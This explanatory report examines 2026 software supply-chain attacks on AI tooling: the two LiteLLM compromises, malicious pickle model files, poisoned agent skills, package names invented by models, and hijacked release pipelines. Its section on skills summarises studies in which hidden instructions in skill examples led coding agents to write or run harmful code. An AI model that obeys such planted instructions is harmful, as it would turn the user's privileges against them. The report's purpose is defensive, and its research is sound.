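The harmful code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the gateway part of the package, so developers who used only the client functions were not affected. In 1.82.8 the attackers added a Python startup file, so the code ran whenever anything on the machine started Python, including the installer itself, even if no program loaded LiteLLM. Both releases passed the usual hash checks because the attackers had published them with genuine credentials.

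Once running, the code collected environment variables, login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted this data and sent it to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports that someone had registered the address the day before. The code also installed a small program that checked regularly for new instructions. On Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across a group of machines, it tried to read every stored secret and install itself on each machine. Removing LiteLLM afterwards would not have helped much, because the attackers would still have had the passwords and the program would have remained.

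People noticed the attack because of a bug in its code, and without the bug it might have gone undetected for many more hours. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was testing a code editor add-on that brought in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency when his computer ran out of memory. The harmful code had started a new Python process, which triggered the startup file, which started another process, and so on. McMahon traced the problem, and FutureSearch reported it publicly. The attackers then flooded the discussion with 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts in under two minutes and used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close it.

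### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

PyPI quarantined the package, which stopped further downloads, and LiteLLM's team worked with the registry to delete the two releases that afternoon. Accounts differ on how long people could install them.

| Source | Time available | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | First upload at 10:39 UTC to quarantine |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | First upload to a quarantine at 11:25 |
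| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Upload to quarantine, by the registry's own account |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | First upload to a quarantine at about 13:38 |

All four describe the same interval but differ on when it ended. The registry's figure is the most credible, since PyPI carried out the quarantine. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also says that the first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so the shorter figures would mean that PyPI quarantined the package well before anyone complained about it. FutureSearch's own chronology has a similar problem, because Snyk says that McMahon opened the public discussion at 11:48, 23 minutes after the supposed quarantine. The figure in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) is probably a mistake. The same notice tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00, which is the safer advice.

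The difference affects how teams estimate their own exposure. Suppose Marlow's pipeline rebuilds the application once a day at a random time and always takes the newest LiteLLM version. The chance that a build falls within a 40-minute window is about 3%, compared with about 11% for a window of 2 hours and 32 minutes. A team that rebuilds every hour would have been hit at least twice during the longer window.

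PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious releases, or roughly 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute, so PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations were taking the newest version automatically. FutureSearch's lower count of 46,996 covers only 46 minutes. Neither count shows how many victims there were, because one busy pipeline may download the same package dozens of times in an hour, and a single download can end up on hundreds of servers if a company copies the finished application to all of them.

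### Who lost what

In August 2026 the security firm CloudSEK published figures on the reach of the LiteLLM attack, which SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reported as more than 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK describes the figures as "reconstructed exposure" and, in a passage quoted by CPO Magazine, warns against reading them as proof that every organisation on the list was compromised or that every credential was stolen. The figures give some idea of how far the attack could have spread, but they shouldn't appear in a risk assessment as a count of victims.

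Snyk lists ten AI projects, including MLflow and CrewAI, as having confirmed impact. Its evidence is that they changed their version rules or opened a security discussion, which careful maintainers would do even if they had lost nothing.

The clearest confirmed victim is Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples. Smalley reports the gang's claim as hundreds of gigabytes in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Mercor did not answer either reporter's questions about the gang's claim.

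Nobody has publicly explained how the gang got from LiteLLM to Mercor's files. Most likely, TeamPCP stole credentials and shared them with the gang, since researchers at the security firm Wiz believed the two groups had started working together. If so, the Mercor breach shows the whole sequence, from a compromised scanner to a stolen database. This remains an inference without an account from Mercor's investigators.

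The commercial damage is easier to establish. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its AI incident database, records that Meta halted its work with Mercor. Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that at least seven class-action lawsuits followed within weeks.

Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Unconfirmed reports said the stolen data included some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. If so, a free package exposed the AI companies' own information through a supplier, and their policies on customer data were irrelevant to the theft.

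### Why a gateway is a rich target

TeamPCP also attacked Checkmarx's KICS scanner. Like Trivy and LiteLLM, it was a good target because, as Snyk points out, all three tools need wide access to do their jobs. While an ordinary application might hold one key for one model provider, a gateway such as LiteLLM holds keys for all the providers in use and handles every prompt and answer in readable form.

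If Marlow ran its gateway from an affected release, the thief would get the keys for all of Marlow's providers, along with any database password or cloud credential on the same machine. The thief could use the keys to run models at Marlow's expense, and there is a market for such stolen access. Depending on their permissions, the keys may also give access to whatever Marlow has stored with a provider. Anyone with a key that permits reading files could read the year of undeleted batch files from the earlier example, which contain 365,000 customer emails.

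LiteLLM says the malicious releases in March did not affect customers of its hosted service or users of its official container image, which bundles the gateway with its packages. The image fixed the version of every package, so it never fetched those releases. The people at risk had installed LiteLLM from PyPI without fixing a version, or had received it through another package, perhaps without knowing.

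### How the method has changed

Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages, often with names similar to popular ones so that developers install them by mistyping. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and a cautious developer can avoid most of the malicious ones by checking the name. Checking the name doesn't help against a malicious release of the real package. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal publishing credentials from developers' machines and use them to compromise more packages, which then reach more developers.

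TeamPCP automated the cycle on npm before it attacked LiteLLM. From 20 March it spread a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. The worm took npm credentials from each infected machine, identified the packages those credentials could publish, and released new versions containing a copy of itself. The new versions kept the original descriptions so that they looked normal. Datadog counted 47 packages in this first wave. Two days later, the server that had supported the worm was also distributing a script that erased the disks of machines that appeared to be in Iran.

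On 27 March the group published two malicious releases of Telnyx, a package for telephone services, this time hiding part of the harmful code in an audio file. PyPI now quarantined releases automatically once enough trusted users had reported them, without an administrator having to act. Quarantine still came 3 hours and 42 minutes after upload, longer than for LiteLLM, because the first report took 26 minutes longer to arrive and the step from that report to quarantine took 45 minutes longer.

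In May a worm reached Mistral's client library, which developers install to call the company's models. Malicious releases of MemTensor packages followed in September, and attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. In November there were malicious releases of agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building AI systems that carry out tasks. The packages that appeared in December were harder to judge by inspection because their harmful part appears only when they are combined, so someone who reviews each package separately may find nothing wrong.

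### What the provider's policy could have done

The March attack fell almost entirely outside what a provider's policy governs. The attackers took the keys from customers' laptops, pipelines and servers. A request with a valid key looks like it came from the customer, so the provider treats it as authorised. The attackers also stole cloud credentials and database passwords, which had nothing to do with the model provider.

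With zero data retention, the thief would at least have had no stored prompts to download. The provider might also notice a sudden change in how someone uses a key, or let customers restrict what each key can do. Those are technical controls, and the restrictions work only if the customer sets them up.

The choice of product matters more here than the provider's terms. If Marlow used a finished chat service, the vendor would manage the packages, although it could make the same mistakes. The Mistral case also shows that a provider can itself be part of the package chain. Customers who install its library depend on how well it protects its releases, which retention terms don't cover.

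A harmful package inside the support assistant could have read Marlow's customer records before the provider received anything, so no provider's policy would have protected them.

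## Model files, agent skills and packages chosen by AI agents

The method that worked against LiteLLM would work on software with no AI in it. AI projects also depend on downloaded model files and on skills, which ordinary software lacks. Skills are sets of instructions for an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands). Sometimes the agent chooses which packages to install.

### Model files

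Suppose Marlow decides not to send customers' emails to a provider, and instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. Providers' retention terms no longer matter, but Marlow now has to trust the model file.

A model consists mostly of numbers, but a file in Pickle, a common Python format, contains a series of instructions for rebuilding the model, which Python carries out while loading the file. The instructions can call almost any function on the machine, so a harmful file can do what a harmful package can, with the same privileges. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such formats code-based. Data-based formats such as Safetensors and GGUF accept only content that fits a fixed layout, which leaves no room for instructions.

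Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, introduced Safetensors in 2022. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) cites a finding that only 6.6% of models had adopted it. Popular new models look much better. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories (each a model's page and files) created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. According to *PickleBall* (2025), people who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the pickle version next to it.

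A safer format protects only against code in the model file itself. Some repositories include separate Python code, which a popular loading library will run if the developer allows it. A model can also contain a backdoor, a hidden change that makes it give bad answers to particular inputs.

Hugging Face scans pickle files with PickleScan, which wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files in Qin and colleagues' tests. Those 177 include all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in the popular repositories. A team that gets a false alarm for one harmless file in four will probably start ignoring the alarms. The researchers' own scanner had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% and caught all 92 malicious files, though on a test set they had built themselves. Another defence is a loader that permits only approved operations, but PickleBall's loader refused 51 of 252 harmless models.

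### Where flagged models end up

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) asked whether developers use models that scanners have warned about. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security firm Protect AI had flagged by January 2026, and searched public code and applications for the models' names.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
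|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Models adapted from a flagged model | 136 | 419 adapted models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Public applications hosted by Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

The most frequently mentioned model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests, so some of these numbers are less worrying than they look. The next is a real product that classifies text as positive or negative. It appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Hugging Face applications, and people have adapted it into 24 other models, only four of which had moved to Safetensors.

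The researchers then analysed 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None of the recurring patterns in this code included a check of the model's origin or hash. The researchers also found 553 places where the code loaded a model in a way that could trigger its particular flaw, with no effective safeguard. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safeguard for the developer to switch on.

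These figures measure exposure. Nguyen and colleagues read the code without running it and relied on automated flags. Qin and colleagues considered all 21 "unsafe" files harmless, so many of the 16,977 models may be harmless too. The missing checks are the stronger finding, because the same code would also load a malicious model.

### Why text can act as code

A skill is a package for agents that contains an instruction file in ordinary language, often with scripts and a list of the packages they need. A tool server is a program that provides an agent with functions, such as searching a calendar, and text explaining how to use them.

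An agent's model receives the user's request, the skill's instructions and any email or web page as text, then writes a command that the harness (the software around the model) runs with the user's privileges. A sentence that changes the command therefore has the same effect as a line of code, whereas an ordinary program only stores or displays text. If Marlow gave its assistant a skill for handling refunds, a malicious passage in the instructions could make the assistant send customer records elsewhere while it processed the refund correctly, and a scanner that looks for suspicious code might not detect the passage.

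In April 2026, Qu, Deng and colleagues, in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, tested how agents respond to harmful skills. They wrote 81 such skills by hand, used a model to expand them to 1,070, and tried each one on eight combinations of harness and model. They put the harmful material in the skills' examples and templates. Depending on the combination, the agent wrote or ran the harmful code in 11.6% to 33.5% of the tests, and ran it in 2.3% to 27.1%.

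The paper contrasts these rates with 0% for skills that openly ordered the agent to do harm. But the researchers tested the open orders only on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, where the hidden version ran in 2.3% of tests, so the disguise helped the attack much less than the contrast suggests. The harness made a larger difference for some models. GLM-4.7 ran the harmful code in 2.4% of tests in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands, which had no protective layer of its own.

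All these tests began with the skill already loaded, so they don't measure how often users would pick a harmful one. The rates for two of the combinations are too low because more than 60% of their runs failed for technical reasons. Scanning the skills for known patterns caught 90.7% of them, and 2.5% got past both the scan and the model's own safeguards. The harnesses' developers confirmed four security problems and had fixed two of them.

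### Old and new threats in skills

Most skill authors are presumably honest, but they make mistakes. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental flaws in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the largest public skill registry, as of March 2026. They scanned the skills automatically, reviewed 3,428 of the results by hand, and tested samples to find out which flaws an attacker could exploit. The attacker in their tests controlled only outside content, such as an email the agent reads.

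| Weakness | Inherited or new | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| A package with a known vulnerability | Inherited | 1,555 skills, but an agent could trigger the flaw in only 47 |
| A flaw in the skill's own code that lets input run as a command | Inherited | 315 skills |
| A risky installation command in the instructions | New | About 910 skills |
| A password or key printed where the agent's model reads it | New | 22 skills confirmed, perhaps 125 more |
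| Hidden commands that run before the skill starts | New | 87 of 200 skills tested with a live agent |

The 1,555 skills with vulnerable packages make up 49.6% of those whose package versions the researchers could determine, but only 3.2% of all skills. The 47 in which an agent could trigger the flaw are about 0.1% of all skills, so the 49.6% figure is defensible but a poor measure of the danger. Flaws in a skill's own code were fewer but much easier to exploit. In a sandbox (an isolated test environment), the researchers exploited 21 of 22 such flaws and none of the 14 vulnerable packages they tried.

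An npm package usually becomes vulnerable when someone discovers a flaw in a dependency version it already uses. By contrast, 78.3% of the vulnerable skills used a package with a publicly known flaw on the day they appeared. Half a year later, authors had removed or updated the package in only 1.7% of cases, even though they had released new versions of more than half of these skills by then.

In the live test, an agent ran the attacker's command with 97 of the 200 skills. In 87 of these cases, the agent copied the attacker's text into a command line and the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, ran the hidden part before the skill started, so the skill's own code was not at fault. When the researchers repeated the 97 cases without a shell, the attack worked in 10. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so the figure of 97 is a poor guide to current products.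 Replacing the shell would help whichever model a company uses.

Neither study tested tool servers or determined how many skills are deliberately malicious. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study of malicious skills in which 84.2% of the harmful behaviour was in the instruction file, so checking only the scripts would have missed most of it.

Providers have more influence here than over npm packages, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make both models and harnesses. A provider can reduce the risk by training its model to refuse suspicious steps or by changing how its harness runs commands. Its terms on data retention and training do not affect either measure.

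### Package names that models invent

When a model writes code, it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register that name and wait for someone to install the package, which security researchers call slopsquatting. Spracklen and colleagues published the original measurement in 2025, using 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the package names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were invented.

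Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names they produced against the live registries in November. The share of names that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the one open-weight model, invented 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for a leading open one. The commercial models have hardly improved on the best of 2024, which also invented 3.6%. These are the newest rates, but providers have since released stronger models. The models also did no searching in the test, and an agent that can consult the registry should do better.

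A package name invented by a model is harmless until somebody registers it. Churilov found 2,282 invented names, and within about six months people had registered 25 of them, at least one with malware. His list of the 104 names that all five models invented had accidentally been public for most of that time. This did not visibly increase registrations, but the sample was so small that only a large increase would have shown. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had removed.

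Checking whether a package exists may not be enough of a defence. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the package names that small, locally run models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. Some of the prompts were deliberately misleading, so the share is probably lower in everyday work.

### Agents that install packages

Agents also choose vulnerable versions of real packages more often than people do. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compared changes that agents and people proposed to software projects. Of the package versions that agents introduced, 2.5% had known vulnerabilities, against 1.6% for people. A fixed version was usually available. The agents' vulnerable choices were harder to fix, because 36.8% required a major upgrade, which can break other code, compared with 12.9% for people.

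One cause is that models reproduce old version numbers from their training data. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave agents 60 programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Most of these cases involved add-ons for GitHub's build service, for which both models chose an outdated version every time. Without those tasks, the rates fall to about 10% and 22%. The rates were zero for the npm and PyPI tasks, because the agents used installers that fetch the newest version or wrote version rules that allow it.

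The researchers' remedy, a program that compares each choice with the registry and rejects outdated versions, corrected more than 90% of the mistakes. But whether a version is the newest doesn't determine whether it is safe. During the March attack on LiteLLM, this program would have accepted only the malicious release.

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested whether AI agents notice unsafe setup instructions in a project's own documentation. They asked agents to set up projects, without mentioning security, in nine combinations of harness and model. The agents caught obviously misspelled package names in 268 of 270 runs, but caught untrusted registries in only 47 of 180. In 270 runs, they never declined to install a version with a known vulnerability, although Claude Opus 4.8 often mentioned the problem after installing it.

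The harness again made a large difference. Opus 4.8 caught one untrusted registry in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 caught another registry in every Copilot CLI run but in none of the Claude Code runs. A company therefore can't judge an agent's safety from the model alone.

### Agents that review packages

The same agents can review packages well when asked. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, Sonnet 4.6 refused a vulnerable package in 2 of 10 runs, but in all 10 when the researchers told it to check versions for known vulnerabilities. In some runs, Opus 4.8 unpacked a suspicious package without installing it, found code that would have sent out secret keys, and declined to continue.

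Language models also help find malware on the registries. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compared detectors by F1, a score that combines how much malware a detector catches with how often its alarms are right. The best combination used a language model and scored 97.0%, slightly above the 95.2% of the best combination without one.

Detection is harder on a live registry, where nearly every package is harmless. *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) describes a system that scanned more than 20,000 new PyPI packages over four months. The scan led to 32 reports, and PyPI confirmed and removed 19 of the packages. Nobody knows how many malicious packages the system missed. The 13 unconfirmed reports are few enough for people to check, but a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless packages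 would have produced about 200 false alarms alongside the 19 confirmed cases.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons found frequent false alarms and answers that changed between runs. Li and colleagues tried to use a language model to confirm flaws in skills. One version found 90.5% of the real flaws, but only 60% of the flaws it reported were real. A stricter version's reports were correct more often, but it missed over a third of the real flaws, so the researchers reviewed all 848 cases by hand.

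An agent can also reject correct information. When Sharma and colleagues' program gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash information about versions newer than its training data, the model sometimes treated the correction as an attack. In one run it rejected a genuine release as nonexistent.

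## Build and release pipelines

A reviewer usually reads a package's source code, but an application installs files that a build pipeline made from that code. Whoever controls the pipeline can make the installed files differ from the source code.

### From a code change to a published package

On a typical public project, a programmer makes a change in a branch (a parallel copy of the code for work in progress) and proposes it to the team. The pipeline tests the proposal, a colleague reviews it, and someone merges it into the main branch. When the team wants to release a new version, the pipeline starts a clean machine, copies the source code onto it, downloads the packages the build needs, and assembles the files that users will install. It may sign these files with a cryptographic key before uploading them to PyPI or npm. Marlow's own pipeline differs mainly in the last step, where it replaces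 the application running on Marlow's servers.

Most of these steps need credentials. The pipeline must be able to read the source code, sign the result and upload it. A company's internal pipeline usually also holds cloud credentials for changing live servers, and its tests may need a database password or a key for a model provider. The pipeline's instructions, called workflows on GitHub, are files stored alongside the source code. Someone who can edit a workflow can often make the pipeline use its credentials for something else or reveal them.

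Harmful code that an attacker adds during the build, rather than to the source, avoids review by the people who read the source and doesn't appear in the history of who changed what. It still reaches the registry under the project's own name.

Cullen (2025) of CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, advises npm developers to give each token as few permissions as possible and to keep untrusted code away from publishing credentials. LiteLLM's pipeline did neither in March 2026, when a compromised scanner read its publishing credentials. From 2 December 2026, GitHub will by default block a trigger in public repositories that can run a workflow with the project's own privileges when an outsider proposes a change. The attackers who took over Trivy got in through a workflow of that kind.

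### Publishing without a stored password

Pipelines have traditionally uploaded packages with a stored token, and anyone who copies the token can publish from any computer until the owner revokes it. Trusted publishing removes the stored token. The maintainer first tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. Datadog Security Labs describes this setting as a policy on who may publish what, and from where. When the pipeline runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement naming the repository and workflow. The registry compares this statement with the maintainer's settings and, if they match, issues a short-lived credential with a narrow purpose.

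Trusted publishing is an improvement because a thief who breaks in a month later finds no publishing password. But in August, InfoQ (2026) described it as optional and unevenly adopted on npm. Until the end of September, npm maintainers who used it still needed a long-lived token for the routine job of moving labels such as "latest", which tell installers which version to fetch by default, according to GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026). The package manager for Apple's Swift language still supports only long-lived credentials for its registries, according to *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (Braden, 2026), which proposes to change this.

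A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source code and which build system produced a package. Trusted publishing helps the registry decide whether to accept an upload, while the attestation lets users check afterwards where the package came from. In March, attackers directly uploaded two malicious LiteLLM releases. If LiteLLM had been publishing attestations and a customer's installer had required them, it would have rejected both releases.

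Neither mechanism helps much when the attacker uses the real pipeline. On 1 June 2026, an attacker published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a worm that stole credentials. In *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, Proulx (2026) recounts that the attacker had taken over a maintainer's account and used it to add a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches. The npm registry accepted the packages because it checked the workflow's file name but not the branch. The packages also had valid attestations. The rules protecting the main branch did not stop the attack because the attacker never touched that branch.

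The attestations in the Red Hat case accurately recorded the temporary branch, but Proulx points out that nobody checked it. A customer whose installer accepted only packages built from the main branch would have been safe. An attestation therefore protects only customers who decide in advance what it should contain and reject anything else.

### How attackers captured LiteLLM's pipeline

The second attack on LiteLLM in 2026 is the best-documented case of a captured pipeline in AI software, because the company published a detailed account two days later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) replaced earlier updates that were partly wrong.

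On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an installation of LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that propose code changes. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file, and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. The agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and LiteLLM had given them an unrestricted one belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. The attacker copied the token and gained control of every repository. Two-factor login did not stop the attacker, because GitHub issues this type of token after the owner has passed the check and does not ask again before sensitive actions.

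That evening the attacker added temporary branches to two repositories. Workflows in those branches sent out the credentials available to the pipeline, which gave the attacker tokens belonging to two engineers who could approve changes. The attacker deleted the records of these runs minutes later, according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). They also got into other internal systems, where they looked mainly for keys to model providers.

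LiteLLM kept its release instructions in a separate repository with strict approval rules. The attacker tried to change the instructions through an ordinary proposal, but could not get it approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pointed the pipeline at a repository whose name differed from the real one's by a hyphen.

LiteLLM's approval rule should have been another obstacle. Normally, an engineer starts a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to release fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, so the relaxation probably made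 the attack less conspicuous rather than making it possible.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and redirects the pipeline |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes container images of the same version |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes records of the release |
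| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security firm Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines it |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the images |

The release came out at 4:40 a.m. California time. It was available on PyPI for about 1 hour and 43 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 32 minutes in March. If Machluf's report was the first, all of the improvement came from earlier detection, because PyPI took 77 minutes to quarantine the release after the report, slightly longer than the 73 minutes in March. The container images stayed up for another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to them.

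### What the October release did

The new release contained a program that stole credentials and another that checked for new instructions every hour. Both ran whenever Python started, as in the second March release. The stolen credentials included the model-provider keys stored in a LiteLLM gateway's database.

LiteLLM's official container image, which had been safe in March, was malicious this time. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, lists the affected tags, which include "latest" and "main-stable". Anyone who ran one of these images during those two and a half hours should treat their credentials as stolen. The company says customers who used its private enterprise release were not affected.

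Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. That is roughly 470 a minute, compared with 780 a minute in March. The rate may be lower because more users have pinned their versions since then, or because Wiz and PyPI counted differently. As with the March figures, the number of downloads is not the number of victims. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this release.

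There is better evidence that the attacker used some of what the program stole. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz said this matched a known type of fraud, in which criminals run models on other people's accounts at the owners' expense. If the attempts began near the end of that period, PyPI had quarantined the package more than two hours earlier. A company that removed LiteLLM as soon as it heard the news but waited until the next day to change its keys would have been too late to prevent such attempts.

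Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker. Australian police have charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack.

### Why the hardening after March did not prevent it

After March, LiteLLM announced a new pipeline with isolated environments, stronger security checks and a clearer separation of releases. According to the Korean summary, the pipeline included the separate release repository and PyPI's trusted publishing. LiteLLM also hired outside auditors to examine the gateway's code and offered rewards for reporting flaws.

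These measures were a sensible response to the March attack, and they seem to have helped somewhat in October, when the approval rules stopped the attacker's first attempt. But the attacker did not need a publishing credential, because the owner's token gave the attacker control over the rules. No restriction inside GitHub can stop an account that is allowed to remove it.

The token was also stored outside the pipeline, in an experiment with AI agents. A team checking the release process would look at the release repository, the build machines and the publishing settings, and would have little reason to look at the experiment. But the experiment affected the pipeline's security because it held a credential that could change the pipeline. The agents needed only a token limited to proposing changes to selected repositories. With such a token, the leak of the master key would still have been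 embarrassing, but the attacker would have had to find another way to the release.

LiteLLM has since revoked tokens across its internal systems and vendors. On 15 November it stopped signing releases with a stored key, and it now uses keyless signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity each time it signs, much as in trusted publishing. This prevents a thief from taking the signing key and using it elsewhere, but it would not have stopped the October release, because the attacker made LiteLLM's pipeline do the signing.

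### What a valid signature shows

LiteLLM states that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A customer who checked the signature would have correctly confirmed that the release came from LiteLLM's pipeline, but could not have learned from it whether LiteLLM still controlled that pipeline.

An attestation gives more detail than a signature, but even a careful reader might have missed the problem. An attestation normally names the repository where the pipeline runs, but it does not always list everything the pipeline fetches during the build. The attacker left the pipeline in LiteLLM's real release repository and changed only where it got the code. This release might therefore have passed the simple check that would have caught the Red Hat packages.

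Comparing the package with the public source code would have exposed the tampering. Singh (2026) made this comparison on the day of the attack in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. The official label for version 1.107.0 pointed to code numbered 1.108.0. The published source archive matched a later state of the project, apart from five edited files. Four of the edits also appear in legitimate releases. The fifth was one extra line in the build settings that added the harmful files, and no public version of LiteLLM's code contains that line. Singh's employer, SafeDep, sells protection against malicious packages, but anyone could have repeated the comparison while the files were online.

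Few companies could compare every release of hundreds of packages with its source. Signatures and attestations are still worth checking because they rule out the more common attack, in which someone with a stolen password uploads a release from another machine. They also force an attacker to take over the pipeline, which in October required a series of steps and left traces. But a customer who installs a release as soon as its signature is verified gets no protection from the signature against an attack like October's.

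### Abandoned repository names on npm

The October attacker had to steal credentials to get past the controls. Researchers at Bloom Security found a flaw in npm's trusted publishing that would have let someone publish without stealing anything.

The flaw was that npm's trusted publishing identified a GitHub repository by the name the package maintainer had entered, rather than by the repository's permanent ID number. If the repository later disappeared or moved, its old name could become available. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains that anyone who claimed the name could then publish the package.

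*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads in total. The article appeared in The Next Web's section for outside contributors and relies on Bloom, which sells security software. That is a small total, averaging fewer than 7,000 downloads per package, and LiteLLM alone normally reaches 10 million in about four days. Bloom also says it stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of the packages, though that package was only vulnerable to takeover, not already taken over.

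GitHub, which runs npm, released a fix for the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm now cancels settings that haven't been validated within 48 hours. To validate a setting, a maintainer must publish successfully within 48 hours of creating it (Smith, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*, 2026). The rule addresses settings that someone created and then forgot, perhaps years before the repository's name became free.

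In April, before Bloom's report, GitHub (2026) had already warned that the new owner of a recycled name could obtain the same identity statement as the old owner and use it to reach cloud accounts. To prevent this, GitHub added permanent ID numbers to the statements, automatically for every repository created after 18 June. It did not apply the same reasoning to npm until October. Maintainers who had followed good advice and adopted trusted publishing could not have seen this weakness from their own settings, and neither could their users.

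### Claude Code's source code

A pipeline can also cause harm without being attacked. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, in the npm package customers use to install it. Anthropic said that the leak resulted from a human error in packaging and exposed no customer data or credentials. The statement is plausible because this kind of package contains the program, and there is no reason to include anyone's conversations in it.

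The package would have correctly passed trusted publishing and provenance attestation checks, because it did come from Anthropic. The useful control is checking the list of files before the upload. Anthropic bore the direct loss. Customers had at most an indirect reason to worry, since the code could help attackers look for flaws in a tool that runs commands on customers' machines.

The same pipeline publishes every new version of Claude Code, so its users depend on Anthropic's release controls, just as users of Mistral's library depend on Mistral's.

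### Where provider policy comes in

It was up to LiteLLM to revoke its master key, narrow the owner's token and keep the office device in the approval process. Red Hat controlled its maintainers' accounts, and GitHub controlled how npm recognised a repository. None of the three was acting as a model provider in these cases, so even excellent data terms from OpenAI or Anthropic gave a deployer no claim on them.

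The provider's policy matters more after the theft, because deleting prompts quickly limits what a thief can read with a stolen provider key. But quick deletion doesn't help Amazon customers whose accounts the attacker used to run models, because they lost money and the attacker didn't need old prompts.

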